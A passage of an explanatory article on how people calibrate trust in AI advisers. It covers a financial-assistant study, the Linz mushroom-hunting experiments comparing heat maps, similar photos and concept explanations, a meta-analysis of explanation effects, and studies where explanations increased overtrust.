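The participants were new to robots, which is an advantage for studying first encounters. Research on video games suggests that tutorials help inexperienced players most, so any large effect of the longer tutorial should have been visible here. The same research suggests that tutorials matter more for complex tasks, and collecting virtual algae may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

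The players are a poorer guide to how trust develops at work. In an earlier survey of more than 500 factory workers, Leichtmann and colleagues found that people worried about robots changing their jobs and disrupting their workflow. Museum visitors have no such worries about CHIMERA and can leave after the third game, whereas a worker may have to meet a production target with the robot every day and will hear from colleagues how it behaved on the last shift.

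### The trust people bring with them

People can also differ in how much they trust a machine after the same introduction. For *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (2023), Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara showed 127 people a two-minute video of a fictional AI banking assistant introducing itself. In one version, the assistant offered to help with deposits and savings if the user connected it to their account. In the other, it said it would connect itself and take care of everything without any effort from the user. People noticed the difference in autonomy, but it had no significant effect on their trust or their intention to use the assistant.

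The researchers then compared the 62 people who rated their trust below the midpoint of the scale with the 36 who rated it above. When asked to describe the assistant in three terms, 46 percent of the high-trust group and 15 percent of the low-trust group used a word that meant it was useful. Six percent of the high-trust group and 30 percent of the low-trust group used a word that suggested danger. High-trust users also had a stronger general tendency to trust, which fits Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer, although answers to the three questions measuring this tendency were not very consistent with one another.

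High-trust users also rated the assistant as more understandable, although they received practically the same information as everyone else. This makes it more plausible that people in the first CoBot Studio game found the robot understandable because they already trusted it.

Schreibelmayr, Moradbakhti and Mara recommend telling low-trust users more about how such an assistant works and high-trust users more about its risks. This would improve calibration if low-trust users trusted it too little and high-trust users trusted it too much. But the assistant did not exist and had no record of good or bad advice, so the experiment could not show which group was closer to the right level of trust.

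## Explanations of an AI adviser's answers

Mara worked with the computer scientist Marc Streit and the Visual Data Science Lab at JKU on a mushroom hunting game to study trust in an AI adviser whose answers can be wrong. An AI app advises the players, and some of them also see explanations of its answers.

### A task with known answers

The app is an image classifier trained on many photos of forest mushrooms to tell the species apart. It names the mushroom in a photo and indicates whether it is edible, and the player decides whether to pick it. According to Ars Electronica, players of the version for the 2021 Ars Electronica Festival in Linz had to fill a digital basket with as many kinds of mushroom as possible and keep inedible and poisonous ones out.

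Mycologists know what each mushroom really is, and the classifier sometimes gets it wrong. Researchers can therefore count how often people accept its right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Let *q* be the share of the app's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they accept. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a mushroom is edible,

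share of correct decisions = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

Suppose the app is right 80 percent of the time, and an explanation leads people to accept 10 percentage points more of all its answers, right and wrong alike. They gain 8 points on the right answers and lose 2 on the wrong ones, so their share of correct decisions rises by 6 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Better decisions can therefore come from more trust alone. Only a wider gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers (*r* and *w*) shows that people have become better at deciding when to trust the app.

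Eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than leaving an edible one. If it is 99 times as bad, picking a mushroom makes sense only when the picker is more than 99 percent sure that it is edible. Someone can therefore agree with the app that a mushroom is probably edible and still sensibly leave it in the forest. In the game, a mistake only spoils a digital basket, so players may be bolder than they would be with real mushrooms.

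### Heat maps, similar photos and concepts

The team tested three kinds of explanation. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for drawing a heat map over a photo to show which parts supported the classifier's answer. The method works with any convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, without retraining.

Such a network turns a photo into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where the photo contains a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture. From these maps, the network calculates a score for every species. To explain the score *y* of one species, Grad-CAM first works out how much the score would rise if the value in a single cell of a feature map rose slightly. It averages this over all *Z* cells of the map, which gives the map a weight:

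αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j*. A map with a large positive weight counts in favour of the species, and one with a negative weight counts against it. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and replaces negative results with zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

In a simplified example with two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell on the mushroom's stem with values 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears warm. A cell on the leaves behind it with values 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which the software sets to zero, so the cell appears cold. The software then stretches the grid over the photo.

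A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the answer, but not which feature of that part. If it highlights the stem, the user can't tell whether the colour, ring or surface mattered. *Grad-CAM* does report that a sharper variant helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. This finding shows that the variant can help people judge a system as a whole, but not that it helps them spot a single wrong answer.

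*Nearest-neighbour examples* are photos from the training data that resemble the new one. The classifier represents each photo as a long list of numbers, and the app finds the training photos whose lists differ least from that of the new photo. A user can compare these photos with the mushroom without knowing anything about neural networks. But similarity is measured using the network's own numbers, so if they don't capture an important feature, the search will miss it too.

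*Network dissection* links feature maps to concepts people can name. Researchers take images in which someone has marked, say, every striped area, and record where a feature map is most active. They then divide the area where the activity and the stripes overlap by the total area the two cover. If the map is active in 50 cells, the stripes cover 40 and 30 cells belong to both, the two cover 60 cells in total and the result is 30/60 = 0.5. If the overlap is large enough, the researchers label the map "stripes". For a new photo, an app can then name the concepts that contributed most to its answer. The user learns what the network responded to, but the labels are approximate, and a map labelled "stripes" may also respond to gills.

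An invented example shows how the same explanation can help or mislead. A player photographs a deadly skullcap, and the app mistakes it for a sheathed woodtuft, an edible lookalike. As an explanation, the app shows three training photos of woodtufts, all with scales on the lower stem. The player sees no scales on the photographed mushroom and leaves it. In another photo of a skullcap, leaves hide the stem, so the mushroom looks just like the woodtufts, and the player picks it with more confidence than the app's answer alone would have inspired. Explanations can also lead people to reject a correct answer, for instance if the heat map for an edible mushroom mostly highlights the moss around it.

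### Explanations and a lesson

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt. All of them saw an AI app's classifications of the mushrooms. One group also saw explanations that combined heat maps with example photos, another received a lesson on how the AI worked, a third received both, and a fourth received neither.

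People who saw explanations made better decisions and had better-calibrated trust than people who did not, in a task where the AI could be wrong. Among the Linz experiments, this is the most direct evidence that one of Mara's three methods improves calibration.

Leichtmann and colleagues had expected the lesson to help as well, but they found that it had no effect on performance. Every participant counted in both comparisons, so a smaller sample does not explain this result. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed.

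A lesson can teach people that a classifier makes mistakes, and roughly how often, but it doesn't tell them whether the classifier is wrong about the mushroom in front of them.

Knowledge of AI had no effect on performance either. More surprisingly, neither did knowledge of mushrooms, which one would expect to help people catch more of the app's mistakes. Perhaps few participants knew enough to identify difficult species from a photo. The researchers measured this knowledge but did not vary it experimentally, so the result is weaker evidence of what training in mushroom identification could achieve.

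### Better decisions without higher trust

The team repeated the test at the festival, where Mara's lab had built an artificial forest inside the JKU Learning Center. Players walked through it with a tablet and looked for ten mushroom objects to scan. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2023), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues compare visitors who saw only the AI's answers with others who also saw heat maps and example photos. In total, 328 people took part.

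Again, people who saw explanations were better at judging whether a mushroom was edible and at deciding whether to pick it. But this time the explanations did not significantly change how much people trusted the app or how willing they were to accept it.

Explanations could improve people's decisions without making them accept more of an app's answers overall. The table shows how, using a hypothetical app that gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones across 100 decisions.

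| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80 | 62 |
| With explanations | 63 of 70 | 17 of 30 | 80 | 76 |

If people rate the app according to how often they agree with it, both groups will give it the same rating.

The better decisions are more convincing as a sign of calibration because the study found no change in trust. If the explanations had simply persuaded people to believe the app, their trust should have risen along with their scores. But trust may have risen too little to detect, and a festival crowd in an artificial forest may have given hasty ratings. The example photos could also have improved people's decisions by teaching them what a species looks like, as pictures in a field guide do, whatever they thought of the app.

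In *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers*, an overview of the project, Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues (2023) write that visual explanations can lead to more adequate trust "and thereby to an improved decision correctness". The online experiment fits this account, but the festival experiment supports only the claim about better decisions, not the one about trust, at least if trust means what people report in a questionnaire.

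In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of judging calibration by general trust ratings that aren't tied to evidence of performance. Alfio Ventura had helped set up the third mushroom experiment. In their study, 418 people in the UK worked through 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions. Unlike the robot tutorials, this design separates the expectations people are given beforehand from the performance they then experience.

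### Similar photos helped most

The first two mushroom experiments showed people heat maps and example photos together, so it was unclear which of the two had helped. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) therefore compared heat maps, nearest-neighbour photos and network-dissection concepts. Each of the 501 participants saw only one version of the app.

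The nearest-neighbour photos improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied between mushrooms. All the types of explanation seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. Humer and colleagues conclude that heat maps may help users less than their popularity among researchers suggests.

The differences between mushrooms limit how far the ranking can be trusted. If example photos are very good at exposing one kind of mistake but no better than heat maps at exposing another, a different selection of mushrooms could change which method ranks first. These differences are still better evidence of calibration than a higher overall score, because they link the benefit to cases where the explanation pointed in the right direction.

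Experiments with other images also favour showing people similar photos. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, had people classify images with the help of an AI. Heat maps could help lay users, but usually no more than seeing three similar training images did. The researchers then repeated the task with 11 machine learning experts, who each judged 30 images. The six who saw similar images did better than the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that lay people's inexperience in reading heat maps is not the only problem with them.

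Humer and colleagues posted a preprint of their comparison in October 2022, so all three experiments used classifiers from that year or earlier. The experiments' findings concern people judging a specialised image classifier that makes mistakes, and a more accurate classifier would leave fewer mistakes to catch.

### Small gains on average

A larger body of evidence is less encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), by Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg, covers 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options and the researchers knew which was correct. The studies that compared AI advice with and without explanations had 7,706 participants.

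Adding explanations to AI advice raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of people's scores were 15 percentage points, this would be a gain of about 1.4 points, or about one more correct decision in 70. AI advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

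Even the small gain is uncertain. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. A study could be at high risk because of how it assigned or excluded participants, for example. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. Explanations that highlight important features, such as heat maps, had an average effect of 0.11, and those that show examples averaged 0.07. This does not refute the Linz ranking, because Haag's studies cover many tasks, from predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan to estimating the fat content of a meal. Comparing photos is a natural way to identify a mushroom but may be of little use in judging a borrower. Haag also argues that an explanation has to suit the task. All three mushroom papers are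 in Haag's reference list and probably in the meta-analysis, so the mushroom results and the average are not independent.

Haag measured correct decisions and acknowledges that this leaves out trust calibration. By the formula above, an explanation could make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and the two effects could largely cancel out in the total. Two experiments published in 2026 looked at what happens when the AI is wrong.

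### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. The team, mostly at Saarland University, included Linda Onnasch, who also worked on the robot eyes. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as grades and English skills, affected the score.

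The charts for the inaccurate scores contained clues to the errors. For one applicant, the bars showed that the final grade had strongly lowered the score and that English skills had also lowered it, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that the score was too low.

The explanations had the opposite effect and increased overtrust in people's behaviour. They made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw the charts corrected them less than people who did not. Those who saw the charts also felt that they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5). People still did not follow the bad scores blindly, and they trusted the system less when its scores were wrong.

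The results may differ from those of the mushroom experiments because these explanations take more work to check. A recruiter has to check each bar against the CV, while a player can see at a glance whether two mushrooms look alike. The inaccurate scores also came in a block of three, all wrong in the same direction, so this experiment was more a test of whether people noticed a biased system than of whether they could pick out a single bad answer among good ones.

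In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than 15,000 dollars. People made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The AI had originally been right 98 percent of the time, but the researchers altered some of the data to make it wrong in half of the cases. This makes the test clean, because accepting more of its answers indiscriminately brings no gain when *q* is 0.5.

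On average, people switched from a right guess to a wrong answer about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong guess to a right answer 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. People who saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate rated the AI as more transparent. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more switches to wrong answers. They also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these judgments were associated with more such switches. Among people who were equally inclined to trust the AI and hold it responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer switches to wrong answers.

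These links are between ratings and behaviour, so they have the same weakness as the indirect effect in the first CoBot Studio game. Participants gave the ratings after the 12 tasks, and someone who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify following it. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and seeing them had a correlation of 0.11 with switching to wrong answers, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200 people. The experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations can cause overtrust, but little evidence that the explanations it tested caused any.

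An explanation can itself also be wrong. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested incorrect explanations with 160 people and describe the result as a misinformation effect. This adds a risk for anyone who learns from an adviser as well as taking its advice.

The form of an explanation also matters, especially now that many people ask chatbots, which give explanations in fluent sentences. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with an AI. Text explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, and adding heat maps reduced this overreliance. Heat maps helped mushroom pickers less than similar photos did, but alongside a persuasive text they gave practitioners something to check against the X-ray.
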